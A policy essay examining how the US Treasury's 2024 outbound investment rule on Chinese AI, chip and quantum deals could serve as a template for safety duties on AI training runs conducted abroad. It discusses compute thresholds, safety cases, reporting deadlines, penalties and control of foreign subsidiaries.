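# The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Rule as a Model for Safety Duties on AI Training Abroad

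## Training runs abroad and laws that follow the developer

The US outbound investment rule, which the Treasury Department published in November 2024, took effect on 2 January 2025. It bars some American investments in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence, advanced chips or quantum technology, and requires Americans to report others. The rule relies mainly on three legal devices. It places its duties on a "US person", which means a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere, a company formed under US law together with its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. It judges that person by what they knew or should have found out. And it identifies the AI systems of concern partly by how much computation went into training them. In October 2026, Treasury proposed an update under the COINS Act, a statute of December 2025, that would drop the computation thresholds for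 AI (*Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act*).

The rule concerns national security and investment, and does not require anyone to train AI models safely. Its legal design still matters for safety because American AI and cloud companies have begun to use large computing sites in Scandinavia and South-East Asia and plan much larger ones in the Gulf. A safety law limited to activity on American soil would not cover models trained at those sites. The question is which parts of the investment rule, if any, could be used to make a developer's safety duties apply when it trains models abroad.

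### What a training run is and what a duty on it would require

The kind of AI model behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers or substantially changes them. In the main phase, software feeds the model text in tokens, pieces a little shorter than an average English word. The model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer users is a separate activity called inference. The same chips can usually do both, so it is hard to tell from the chips alone which one a facility is doing.

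Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run. As a rule of thumb, it is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A small model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A model with a hundred times the parameters and a thousand times the tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. The formula also leaves out later phases in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems.

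An outsider who knows neither number can instead estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the length of the run. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), training compute "can be estimated independently". This helps explain why lawmakers have liked compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

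A training-run duty is a safety obligation that a developer owes before or during training, whereas most product law applies only at release. The lightest version requires the developer to notify an agency before starting a run above some size. Heavier versions require security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, or periodic tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The case for acting this early is that a spy can copy the weights as soon as the run produces them, and a company can use a model internally long before any customer sees it.

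The most demanding version is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. For a training run, the main claim might be that no version of the model will be able to give a novice serious help with a pathogen during the run. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the developer removed certain material from the training data, that tests on partly trained versions found no such ability, and that staff will halt the run if a test result crosses a set threshold. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

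Where a developer trains matters more for some of these obligations than for others. A developer can file a notice from anywhere and run most tests over a network. But a claim about physical security depends on facts about a particular building, and abroad, a foreign company operating under foreign law may own that building and the chips in it.

### Territory and nationality

States mostly make law for their own territory. Territorial jurisdiction covers anything anyone does on a state's soil, and it is the easier kind to enforce because the inspectors, courts and machines are all in one country. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise, so a safety statute that did not mention foreign training runs would probably not cover them.

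The location of a training run can be ambiguous, because engineers in San Francisco can start, monitor and correct a run on machines in Abu Dhabi. A US law based on where the chips are would not cover that run. It would be covered if the law were based on where decisions are made, but the company could then avoid the law by moving a few engineers abroad.

Nationality jurisdiction avoids the puzzle because it binds a state's own people and companies wherever they act. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American living in France who had ignored a summons to testify at a trial in Washington. Since 1998, the federal ban on bribing foreign officials has covered American citizens and companies even when the bribery takes place entirely abroad. For companies, though, nationality usually means the place of incorporation. A Delaware corporation stays American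 when it rents a data centre in Norway, but a subsidiary it sets up under Norwegian law is a Norwegian company, so a duty on Americans does not automatically bind it.

Nationality jurisdiction also does not displace the host country's authority. An American agency cannot send inspectors into a Norwegian or Emirati data centre without that government's consent. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A US duty to keep information about a run confidential could conflict with such an order from the host. The US does have leverage over the developer, whose headquarters, staff and bank accounts are mostly in the United States.

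Two sites show how duties based on territory and nationality differ. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42, leases 58 megawatts (MW) of AI computing capacity in Barker, New York, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI is due to use a campus whose chips will probably belong to G42. A purely territorial American duty would cover Core42 in New York and miss OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and a duty on American nationals alone would do the reverse. Treasury's definition of a US person would cover both, because it includes anyone in the United States as well as American nationals.

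American chip controls already treat foreign data centres differently depending on where the company behind them is based. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule exempts qualifying users that have a US headquarters or a US-headquartered parent, subject to reporting by the supplier. This exemption makes offshore computing somewhat easier for the firms that a training-run duty would address.

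### How much has moved abroad by late 2026

Most large-scale AI computing is still in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of the world's high-performance AI compute at around 75% in 2025. The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI has identified are all American, and the computing equipment in each draws between 636 and 1,246 MW. Data centres rented from foreign companies can also be in the United States. Anthropic's $45 billion deal with the London firm Nscale is for a campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Anthropic's own data centre venture is also starting with American sites, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic brings in Macquarie, GIC to fund new data centres*.

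Ownership is similarly concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The two percentages measure different things and cover different sets of chips. Still, a duty based on territory and one based on nationality would probably reach many of the same machines for now, so the choice between them matters mainly for what companies build or rent next.

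Some of that is abroad. The table below separates working capacity from plans. The figures for the two working sites come from Globaia's copy of the Epoch data. Those for the sites under construction come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, and those for the Saudi project from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that was standard for training a few years ago. The table covers only a selection of sites, since American cloud companies serve customers from many other countries.

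| Site | American company involved | Working capacity | Planned or projected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave; use by OpenAI is speculative | 42 MW, about 51,000 H100-equivalents | | Globaia |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle, the likely owner | 72 MW, about 84,000 | | Globaia |
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft, the likely user | None in July 2026 | 92 MW, about 265,000, by the end of 2026 | Epoch AI |
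| Abu Dhabi, UAE | OpenAI | None in the November 2026 estimate | 200 MW, about 253,000, in December 2026; 1,000 MW, about 2 million, in January 2028 | Epoch AI |
| Humain, a Saudi firm | An unnamed US customer | | 50 MW | The National |

The Abu Dhabi campus deserves the closest attention. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings have been built and are entering commissioning, the testing stage before use. Epoch's dates are less certain than they look because its latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025. If the full gigawatt arrives in early 2028, the campus would be large enough for serious training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, estimated that on current trends the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

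The data center project in Narvik, Norway, shows why regulators should treat company announcements with caution. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* said the site would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with OpenAI as an initial customer. OpenAI never finalized the agreement. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported that Microsoft would rent 30,000 newer chips at the site, on top of an earlier commitment. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* says that rental will start in 2027. The site is still under construction and an American company will probably still use it, but Microsoft's plans differ from OpenAI's, and a regulator who had relied on the press release would have been watching the wrong developer.

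It is harder to establish whether anyone trains frontier models (the most capable of their time) at foreign sites. No public evidence shows an American developer training one abroad. This is only weak evidence that none does, since developers seldom say where they train and Epoch's data do not separate training from inference. The size of the sites is a better clue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100 MW data centre as "no longer frontier-training scale", and both working sites in the table are smaller than that. The Øvrebø site has about a twentieth of the computing power of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

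A site too small for frontier training can still matter legally. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If the Øvrebø site ran at 40% of its peak speed for 90 days, it would complete about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Governments have so far set compute thresholds from about 10^23 to 10^26, so one modest building in Norway could exceed all of them in that time. This estimate assumes the 40% rate and that the whole site works on one model, but even a small fraction of that computation would exceed the lower thresholds.

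### Why companies go abroad

The recorded motives for training abroad are commercial. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries and found that speed matters most. A one-year delay costs an American site about $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double. They estimate that a data centre takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, without accounting for the war with Iran. Brookings also cites permitting delays and local moratoriums in the United States, as well as foreign subsidies and Gulf investment money. Lee (2026) noted in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that while OpenAI was signing agreements in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2026, regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to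 $30 billion.

Developers also have commercial reasons to train models at home. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. In the Carnegie model, a long war would drop the UAE from first place to sixth, about 7.8% behind the United States in value.

No public evidence shows an American developer moving a training run abroad to avoid safety rules, and Brookings does not list such rules among the reasons for building overseas. The closest example of a regulatory motive is OpenAI's decision to pause its Stargate project in Britain, which Quartz (2026) attributes to high energy costs and the country's regulatory environment. That phrase could as easily refer to planning permission or grid connections as to AI safety, and OpenAI was holding back from building abroad rather than leaving the United States.

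The incentive to move training abroad could still grow. Brookings notes that training is far less tied to a location than inference, which works better close to users, so training is the easier part of the business to move. The Carnegie figures suggest that a duty might push training abroad if it delays a run. A new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A notice that takes a lawyer an afternoon would hardly matter by comparison, but a safety case that kept a large cluster waiting for a regulator's answer might, although the owner could rent the chips out or serve users with them in the meantime. A developer with capacity already running in Abu Dhabi could avoid the wait by starting the run there, unless the duty also applied abroad.

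## 2023 to 2024: banned deals and reportable deals

Under the 2024 rule, American investors determine for themselves whether a planned investment is banned, reportable or unrestricted, and no official approves it in advance. Congress had spent several years on a different design, in which a government board would review deals one at a time. Anyone drafting a safety duty on training runs would have to choose between the same two designs.

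### From a review board to self-classification

The board was modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews some foreign purchases of American businesses and can restrict them on national security grounds. When Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2018, some members also proposed controls on American investment abroad. Business pressure helped weaken or remove those provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

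The idea came back as the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, which would have created a committee with power to review and block investments abroad. The House passed it in February 2022 as part of a larger package, but Congress left it out of the CHIPS and Science Act that August, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress may tighten scrutiny of US investment in defense technologies* (2022). A June 2022 draft kept the power to block deals, according to Morrison Foerster's *Lawmakers Continue Push for Review of Outbound Investments*. Three House members tried again in May 2023 with the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023* (House of Representatives, 2023). Faegre Drinker (2023) counted at least 13 agencies and departments on the proposed committee.

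Three months later, President Biden acted without Congress and without a committee. His Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), directed Treasury to define two categories of deal. Americans would have to report deals involving technologies that may contribute to a threat to national security, and stay out of deals where the threat is "particularly acute". Treasury took 15 months and two rounds of public comment to turn this into the 2024 rule. The rule stays in force until Treasury finishes new regulations (HSF Kramer, *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026). The comment period on the proposed replacement, the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), runs until 7 December 2026.

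In a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until an official permits it. Under self-classification, the investor decides which category a deal falls into and acts on that decision, and Treasury can penalize a wrong classification later. Self-classification costs the government little. Treasury expected at most 318 notifications a year and staff costs below $2 million in the first budget year, according to its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the rule. But an investor who wrongly decides that a deal is unrestricted files nothing, so Treasury has to find the deal itself, for example in commercial databases.

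A developer could classify a training run more easily than an investor can classify a deal, because the developer knows its own chips, data and plans, while the investor has to find out what another company is building. Letting developers classify their own runs by size could therefore work quite well. It is harder to let them classify runs by danger, because that takes judgment and they have a commercial interest in the answer.

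### Why American money was thought to be harmful

China does not lack capital, so a rule against American investment needs a reason beyond the money. Biden's order cites the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investments, including a better reputation, managerial help, contacts with other investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier fundraising later. For instance, a start-up backed by a famous Californian venture firm can recruit engineers more easily. The order adds that countries of concern remove barriers between their civilian and military sectors, so a commercial firm's progress may help an army.

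Treasury relied on this theory when it refused to exempt small deals. One commenter had suggested exempting investments of up to $10 million that buy no more than 5% of a company's equity. Treasury answered that even a small investment can bring a company valuable contacts and approval, particularly if the company is young. The October 2026 proposal departs slightly from this position because it would apply only to investments above $50,000 (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

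The theory is plausible, but Treasury offered little quantitative evidence for it. It said the security benefit was hard to quantify and acknowledged that investors from other countries might replace the Americans. A replacement investor could bring the same money but fewer useful contacts, so the rule could still achieve something. How much would depend on how many of those contacts only Americans can offer.

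### How the rule sorts a deal

An investor who is a US person first checks whether the transaction is one of six kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of covered transaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Buying equity, or an interest that can turn into equity | A venture fund buys 4% of an unlisted AI start-up in Shenzhen |
| Lending on terms that resemble ownership | A lender receives a share of the borrower's profits or the right to appoint a director |
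| Converting an interest into equity, if the investor acquired the interest on or after 2 January 2025 | The fund exchanges a convertible loan for shares |
| Acquiring, leasing or developing land, operations or other assets in a country of concern | A chip company leases a site in Wuhan for a new Chinese subsidiary that will design chips |
| Entering a joint venture with a person of a country of concern, anywhere in the world | An American and a Chinese firm set up a robotics company in Singapore |
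| Joining a non-US investment fund as a limited partner, who supplies money without managing it | A pension fund puts $10 million into a foreign fund that it knows will probably invest in Chinese AI, and the fund does so |

The second check is whether the company on the other side of the deal is a covered foreign person, as it generally must be for the rule to apply. This usually means a Chinese person or firm that carries out a listed technical activity. The term also includes a company that has a stake in or power over such a firm and depends on it for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending. The investor's duties also depend on what it knew or should have found out about these facts.

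The technical activity then determines the category. For AI, the rule bans investment in a company that develops a system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that intends its system for such use. It also bans investment if the system's training compute exceeds a threshold, normally 10^25 operations. A deal is reportable if the company's system falls outside the ban but is designed partly for military or surveillance use, is trained with more than 10^23 operations, or is intended for certain other uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots. Similar pairs of tests apply to chips. For quantum technology, the rule contains only bans.

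A deal that would otherwise be reportable is also banned if the company appears on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations.

Finally, the investor checks whether one of the rule's ten exceptions applies. Most cover situations in which an American is unlikely to provide help along with money. Americans may buy publicly traded shares, shares in registered mutual funds and most derivatives. A limited partner may invest up to $2 million in a fund, or more with a binding promise that the fund will not use the partner's money for a covered deal. Employees may accept company stock as pay. The exceptions for shares and funds do not apply if the investor receives more than the standard protections for minority shareholders, because such an investor is no longer passive.

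Suppose the Shenzhen start-up in the table makes a modest model for controlling warehouse robots. The fund may buy its 4% but must report the purchase. If the start-up had trained the model with more than 10^25 operations, the fund could not buy at all. If the start-up were listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the fund could buy ordinary shares there without telling Treasury, whatever the size of the model.

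The fourth kind of transaction comes closest to regulating a training run. An American developer that leased a building in Shanghai and set up a Chinese subsidiary there to train a very large model would be making a banned investment. The same project in Norway or the UAE would normally fall outside the rule, because neither is a country of concern. Even in China, simply buying computing time is not one of the six kinds of transaction the rule covers.

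### Reports, exemptions and penalties

An investor must report a deal electronically within 30 days after its completion date, which Treasury defines as the earliest date on which any interest, asset or right passes to the investor. The report describes both parties and their owners, the commercial reason for the deal, its value, and the technical activity that makes it reportable. It also lists the foreign company's officers and directors and any known uses and users of its products.

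The chief executive or an authorised designee must certify that the report is accurate and complete to the best of the filer's knowledge. A knowingly false statement can be a crime. The investor must keep the report and its supporting documents, including marketing material and background research on the target, for ten years. Treasury estimates that a report takes 50 hours to prepare and costs about $11,000 to $14,500 in labour.

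An investor who learns only after completing a deal that it was banned or reportable has 30 days from that discovery to report it. Treasury may ask questions after any filing, but it may send only an automatic acknowledgement. The investor can go ahead with a reportable deal without waiting for a reply. Treasury says it collects these reports to see where money is going and to improve the rule.

The national interest exemption is the closest thing in the rule to a licence. The Treasury secretary can exempt a deal after consulting other departments and considering, for example, its effect on supply chains or American technological leadership, and can attach binding conditions. Treasury expected to grant exemptions only in exceptional circumstances. It set itself no deadline for answering requests and declined to create an appeals process. It will not exempt a banned deal that has already closed.

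The maximum civil penalty for a violation in late 2024 was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also cancel a banned deal or force the investor to sell its stake.

### What a reportable or prohibited training run would look like

A law built on the same pattern would cover training runs instead of investments. It would not need the concept of a covered foreign person, since the developer itself carries out the activity of concern. A run would be reportable if its planned training compute exceeded a lower threshold, and prohibited if it exceeded a higher one or had some other dangerous feature.

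The tests based on intended use would need rewriting, because a developer rarely trains a frontier model for one purpose, and a model may be useful for designing a pathogen even if nobody intended it. A safety law would have to base its tests on the abilities the developer should expect the model to acquire. The use of lists could carry over more easily. For example, a training run that is reportable at a secure data centre could be prohibited at one listed as having failed a security inspection.

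A report would identify the developer, the location, the owner of the chips, the planned amount of computation, the safety tests and the security measures. An executive could certify these facts much as an investor does. But nobody can honestly guarantee that a model which does not yet exist will never help a novice make a weapon, so the executive should certify the evidence and the plan, and leave forecasts of what the model could do to a separate assessment. Keeping records for ten years would also be useful, although the developer should probably keep logs and test results rather than extra copies of a dangerous model's weights, which someone could steal.

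The 30-day deadline is too late for a training run. The managerial help and introductions that worry Treasury may continue for years after an investment closes, so a report in the first month comes before most of them. But by the end of a training run, the weights exist and the developer may already be using them internally. If a run lasted 90 days and the developer had another 30 to report it, the government might not learn of it until 120 days after it began.

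Counting the 30 days from the start of training would be better but still too slow. At the rate estimated earlier, the Øvrebø site in Norway would complete about 5 × 10^25 operations in those 30 days, five times the amount at which the 2024 rule bans investment in a Chinese developer.

The developer therefore has to report a run before it starts. The 2024 rule allows investors to file early, but they must update the report within 30 days after completion if important facts have changed. A training-run duty could require early filing and much faster updates, since developers often extend runs or change them midway. A developer that discovers an unexpected dangerous ability should have only days to report it, because the 30 days that the investment rule gives for late discoveries would be a third of a 90-day run.

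Early notice is of limited use if the government has no time to react, so a notice rule could add a waiting period like the one in American merger law. Companies planning large mergers must notify the antitrust agencies and then generally wait 30 days before closing. A developer could avoid most of the delay from a similar wait by filing while the cluster was still busy with other work.

### Replacing forced sales and fines based on deal value

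Forced divestment is an imperfect remedy even for an investment, because an investor that sells its shares cannot take back the introductions it has made or the advice it has given. Forcing the sale of a trained model would make matters worse by giving the weights to somebody else.

The natural substitute would be an order to stop the run, secure the weights and not use them. In serious cases the government could require the developer to delete them. The Federal Trade Commission did this in a consumer protection case in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. But deletion is hard to verify, and the developer's staff would still know how to repeat the run. The owner of a data centre abroad might also hold backup copies, and an American order to the developer would not automatically bind that owner.

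The fine also needs a new basis, because a developer that trains a model on its own chips makes no transaction whose value the government could double to set the fine. Only the fixed maximum of $368,136 would apply. A new 100 MW data centre at full capacity earns about that much in 80 minutes, according to the Carnegie figures cited earlier, so the fine would deter almost nobody.

One alternative is to price the computation at market rental rates, whoever owns the chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 90 days of the Øvrebø site's full capacity would be worth about $220 million, and a fine of twice that would be $440 million. This method uses information that the developer already reports. However, it would punish a small but dangerous run too lightly, so the law would also need a substantial minimum fine or a fine tied to the company's revenue. A daily penalty would give the developer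 another reason to stop an ongoing run.

### Keeping Americans out and keeping them careful

The largest difficulty is that the two laws have different purposes. The investment rule succeeds when an American walks away from a dangerous deal, while a safety duty on training is supposed to make the developer train the model with proper precautions. If the developer instead abandons the project and a foreign company with weaker precautions trains a similar model, the American has complied with the law, but the world may be no safer.

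This difference affects much of the rule. Treasury did not have to describe how to invest safely in a Chinese military AI company, because it banned such investments. A safety agency would need standards for tests and security, and people able to judge whether a developer had met them. The 2024 rule also lets an American executive at a foreign firm avoid liability for directing a banned deal by staying out of the decision. If an executive stayed out of decisions about a training run, that could remove the person most likely to insist on precautions.

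The exceptions for passive investors would cause similar trouble in a safety duty. Americans who are less involved are less of a concern under the investment rule, but a developer could exploit such an exception to a safety duty by paying a foreign contractor to conduct the training run and keeping only the right to use the finished model. The law should place more responsibility on whoever orders and benefits from a run, even if they do little of the work themselves.

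One exception does suit a safety law. Treasury can except certain deals when another country has measures that address the same risks. An American agency could likewise accept a review by a competent regulator in the country where the training run takes place. This would spare the developer a second, overlapping review and reduce conflict with the host government.

The legal basis would probably have to change as well. Biden's order relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign dealings in response to a threat originating wholly or largely abroad. Chinese military technology fits that description, but an American company's careless testing of its own model in Norway does not fit it well. The act might support a duty to protect model weights from foreign spies, but a broader safety duty would have a stronger legal basis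 in a new statute.

The mismatch is smaller for reportable deals, because the investor may proceed after doing what the law requires. A duty to report a training run works the same way with an earlier deadline, so only the outright ban needs a different design.

### Would an accepted safety case solve the problem?

Congress could prohibit the largest training runs unless an agency had accepted the developer's safety case. This would formally resemble the existing ban with its national interest exemption, but it would work as a licensing system, because developers would routinely ask for permission and the agency would have to grant it whenever the safety case was good enough.

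An American developer planning a large training run in Abu Dhabi might submit a safety case like the pathogen example given earlier. The agency could accept it on condition that the developer tests the model after each tenth of the planned computation and reports bad results within two days. Unlike an unconditional ban, this would let the run go ahead while requiring the developer to keep meeting the conditions until it ends.

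If the agency rejects the case, the developer must improve it or abandon the training run. Abandoning the run leaves the mismatch in place, because a foreign competitor could still train a similar model. But the ban now applies only to runs that the developer cannot show to be acceptably safe, so the developer has a strong reason to improve its precautions before seeking approval.

Treasury's exemption procedure would need considerable changes to do this job. It has no deadline for decisions, which is tolerable for rare exemptions but would be hard to justify for routine permissions, where a delay could hold up an expensive cluster. Congress would have to set a time limit and decide what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let risky runs through whenever the agency was short of staff. Automatic refusal would allow officials to block runs without giving reasons, but with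 a quick right of appeal it is probably the better choice, at least for the few largest runs, where a mistaken approval could do the most harm.

The criteria would need to change too. The investment exemption lets officials weigh American technological leadership, and a developer could cite that to seek approval for almost any frontier run. Officials should judge a safety case only on whether the run is acceptably safe. If the president wants the power to allow an unsafe run for strategic reasons, the statute should make that a separate decision.

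A rule on AI training abroad should keep Treasury's refusal to grant exemptions after the fact. Otherwise, a developer could finish a training run before asking for an exemption, then argue that deleting a valuable model would be wasteful.

With these changes, the system would look more like the review board that Congress considered in 2022 than the self-classification that replaced it. The developer would still classify its run by size, but government experts would judge the safety case. That would take far more work per filing than Treasury's investment reports do, though there would probably be many fewer filings.

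Requiring prior acceptance rather than a report would also help with runs abroad, because the agency could refuse to accept a claim about a foreign building's security until an independent inspector had checked it. The developer would then have to get the inspector access from the owner and the host government before training began, while it could still choose another site.

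## The 2024 rule abroad: foreign subsidiaries and American executives

A requirement to submit a safety case would achieve little if American developers could avoid it by setting up a company abroad. Treasury faced a similar problem with investors. The 2024 rule binds US persons wherever they act and makes them responsible for foreign companies they control. It also bars American executives at other foreign firms from approving deals that would be illegal for an American to make. Under these provisions, the duty and the penalty for breaching it fall on the American, not the foreign company.

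### Who counts as a US person

US citizens, permanent residents, entities incorporated in the United States and anyone present in the country all count as US persons. A foreign branch, which is an office or operation with no separate legal existence, has the same status as its company, so an American developer that trained a model through a Norwegian branch would owe any training-run duty directly.

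The Treasury Department explained that an American company remains a US person when a foreign firm owns it, but that owning the company does not make the foreign firm a US person. A foreign firm's employee in an American office is also a US person, but employing that person does not alone make the firm one.

Commenters objected to the reach of the definition. One worried about Americans who work for companies in third countries, and Treasury replied that leaving them out could make the rule easier to circumvent. Another wanted to delete "any person in the United States", which covers even a foreigner changing planes. Treasury kept the phrase because people can gain knowledge and contacts in the United States that would be valuable to a Chinese firm. It expected the phrase to cause problems for few travellers, and thought those few could plan around it.

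Physical presence is a more awkward test for training than for deals, which have identifiable parties and a completion date. Dozens of people in several countries may work on one training run for months. Suppose an engineer in the San Francisco office of a London lab restarts a run in Norway after a crash. The engineer is a US person, but the lab is not. A duty copied word for word from the rule could fall on the engineer, who has no power to order safety tests, and miss the lab, which does.

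A training law should instead place the duty on the organisation conducting the run, and cover a foreign organisation if its staff do a substantial part of the work in the United States. Without the word "substantial", a foreign lab could come under American law because an employee typed one command while visiting the country.

### Foreign companies under American control

Because a foreign subsidiary is not a US person, the 2024 rule places duties on the parent of a "controlled foreign entity". A US person is a parent if it holds more than 50% of the votes in the foreign company or on its board. General partners, managing members, and investment advisers to funds also count as parents.

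Companies often own one another in layers, so the rule sets out how to count indirect holdings. If the American company is the parent of the intermediate company, it counts all of that company's holdings. If it has 50% or less of the intermediate company, it counts only a proportionate share of them. It then adds any votes it holds directly. The examples below are invented.

| What the American developer owns | Votes it counts in the Norwegian company | Controlled foreign entity? |
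|---|---|---|
| All of the Norwegian company | 100% | Yes |
| 60% of a Dutch company that owns 60% of the Norwegian one | 60% | Yes |
| 50% of a Dutch company that owns all of the Norwegian one | 50% | No |
| 50% of a Dutch company that owns 98% of the Norwegian one, plus the other 2% directly | 49% + 2% = 51% | Yes |

Multiplying the stakes would give 36% in the second example, so the method stops a developer from reducing its control on paper by adding layers. The rule does not add shareholder votes to board votes, so 20% of one and 15% of the other do not count as 35%. Commenters also asked Treasury to count only the company at the top of the chain as a parent, but it decided that an American company in the middle is a parent too.

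If the subsidiary makes a deal that an American would have to report, the parent must report it. The parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to prohibit and prevent deals that would be banned for an American. One commenter wanted to remove the word "all", and another wanted to replace the duty to prevent such deals with a duty to report them. The Treasury Department rejected both ideas. It said that without the duty to prevent these deals, a parent could effectively make them through its subsidiary, and that without "all", a parent might think that taking only some of the reasonable steps was enough.

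Treasury lists five factors that it may consider, among others, when it judges a parent's efforts. It wrote them for investments, but each has a fairly natural equivalent for a subsidiary that trains models.

| Treasury's factor | Possible equivalent for a training subsidiary |
|---|---|
| Compliance agreements between parent and subsidiary | A contract forbids any run above the threshold until the parent confirms that the agency has accepted the safety case |
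| Governance or shareholder rights, and their use | The parent's directors vote on each large run, and dismiss managers who start one without approval |
| Regular staff training and internal reporting | Staff learn which changes to a run need fresh approval, and send bad test results to the parent within a day |
| Documented internal controls | The cluster's software blocks any job above a set size until someone at the parent unlocks it |
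| Documented testing or audits | Auditors compare the chips' activity logs with the runs that the subsidiary declared |

The fourth row is probably the most useful. An investor's parent company mostly has to rely on policies and votes, but an AI developer may also own the training code, pay for the chips and control the passwords. Treasury said that if a measure is reasonable in the circumstances, the US person should take it. By that standard, a developer that could easily have locked the cluster but only emailed a policy to Oslo would not have done enough.

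The wording would still need to change, because the aim is not to prevent the training run. "Reasonable steps" should include paying for the tests, giving the safety team access to partly trained versions of the model, and stopping the run if the results are bad.

The standard itself also has a gap. If the parent takes every reasonable step and the subsidiary goes ahead anyway, the parent has complied and the subsidiary was never bound. This is fair to a parent with 51% of the votes and a strong-willed partner. One commenter doubted that such a parent could stop a deal, and Treasury answered only that the parent should be able to influence the subsidiary's compliance systems. A wholly owned subsidiary has no outside shareholder who could resist the parent, so the law could treat its training runs as the parent's own. American sanctions on Iran already do something similar. Since 2012, a US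 parent has been liable for civil penalties if a foreign company it owns or controls does business with Iran that would be illegal for an American.

The parent's reporting duty would need fewer changes to cover training. It has no "reasonable steps" qualification, so the parent must file whether or not it tried to learn about the deal. For training, the parent would have to file before the run starts, so it would have to require the subsidiary to disclose its plans early.

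The 2024 rule excepts certain transactions between a parent and its controlled foreign entity, including those that maintain listed activities the entity was already engaged in before 2 January 2025. A law on AI training should not copy this exception unchanged, because it could permanently exempt any foreign subsidiary that had trained a large model before the law took effect. Exempting only the training runs already under way on that date would be safer.

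### Joint ventures held at 50% or less

Suppose an American developer and an Emirati partner each hold half the votes in a company that trains models in Abu Dhabi. The voting test requires more than half, so the company is not a controlled foreign entity unless the developer qualifies as a parent in some other way. The developer would qualify if it appointed three of five directors with equal votes, which would give it 60% of the board's voting power. It would also qualify if it were the venture's managing member, even with a small share of the votes. Otherwise, a duty copied from these provisions would require nothing of the developer when the venture trains a model.

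The rule forbids actions intended to evade its prohibitions, so a developer that gave up one vote purely to escape a duty might still be liable. Its motive would be hard to prove, however, because many partners want equal votes for ordinary commercial reasons.

The Treasury Department chose a numerical test so that Americans could easily tell whether they had to supervise a foreign company. That is an advantage, but votes are a poor measure of control over a training run. A developer with 40% of the votes and the only passwords to the cluster has more control than a shareholder with 60% who only collects dividends. A training law could keep the 50% test and also make a developer responsible if it can start, stop or change the run. Some borderline cases would be disputed, though a developer usually knows whether it can stop a run.

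Another option is to copy how the investment rule treats joint ventures with Chinese partners. The rule applies when the American partner enters the venture, however small its share. A training law could do the same for partners of any nationality. Before contributing model weights, code, chips or staff to a venture that will train large models, the developer would have to obtain contractual rights to advance notice, safety tests, inspections and a halt if the tests go badly.

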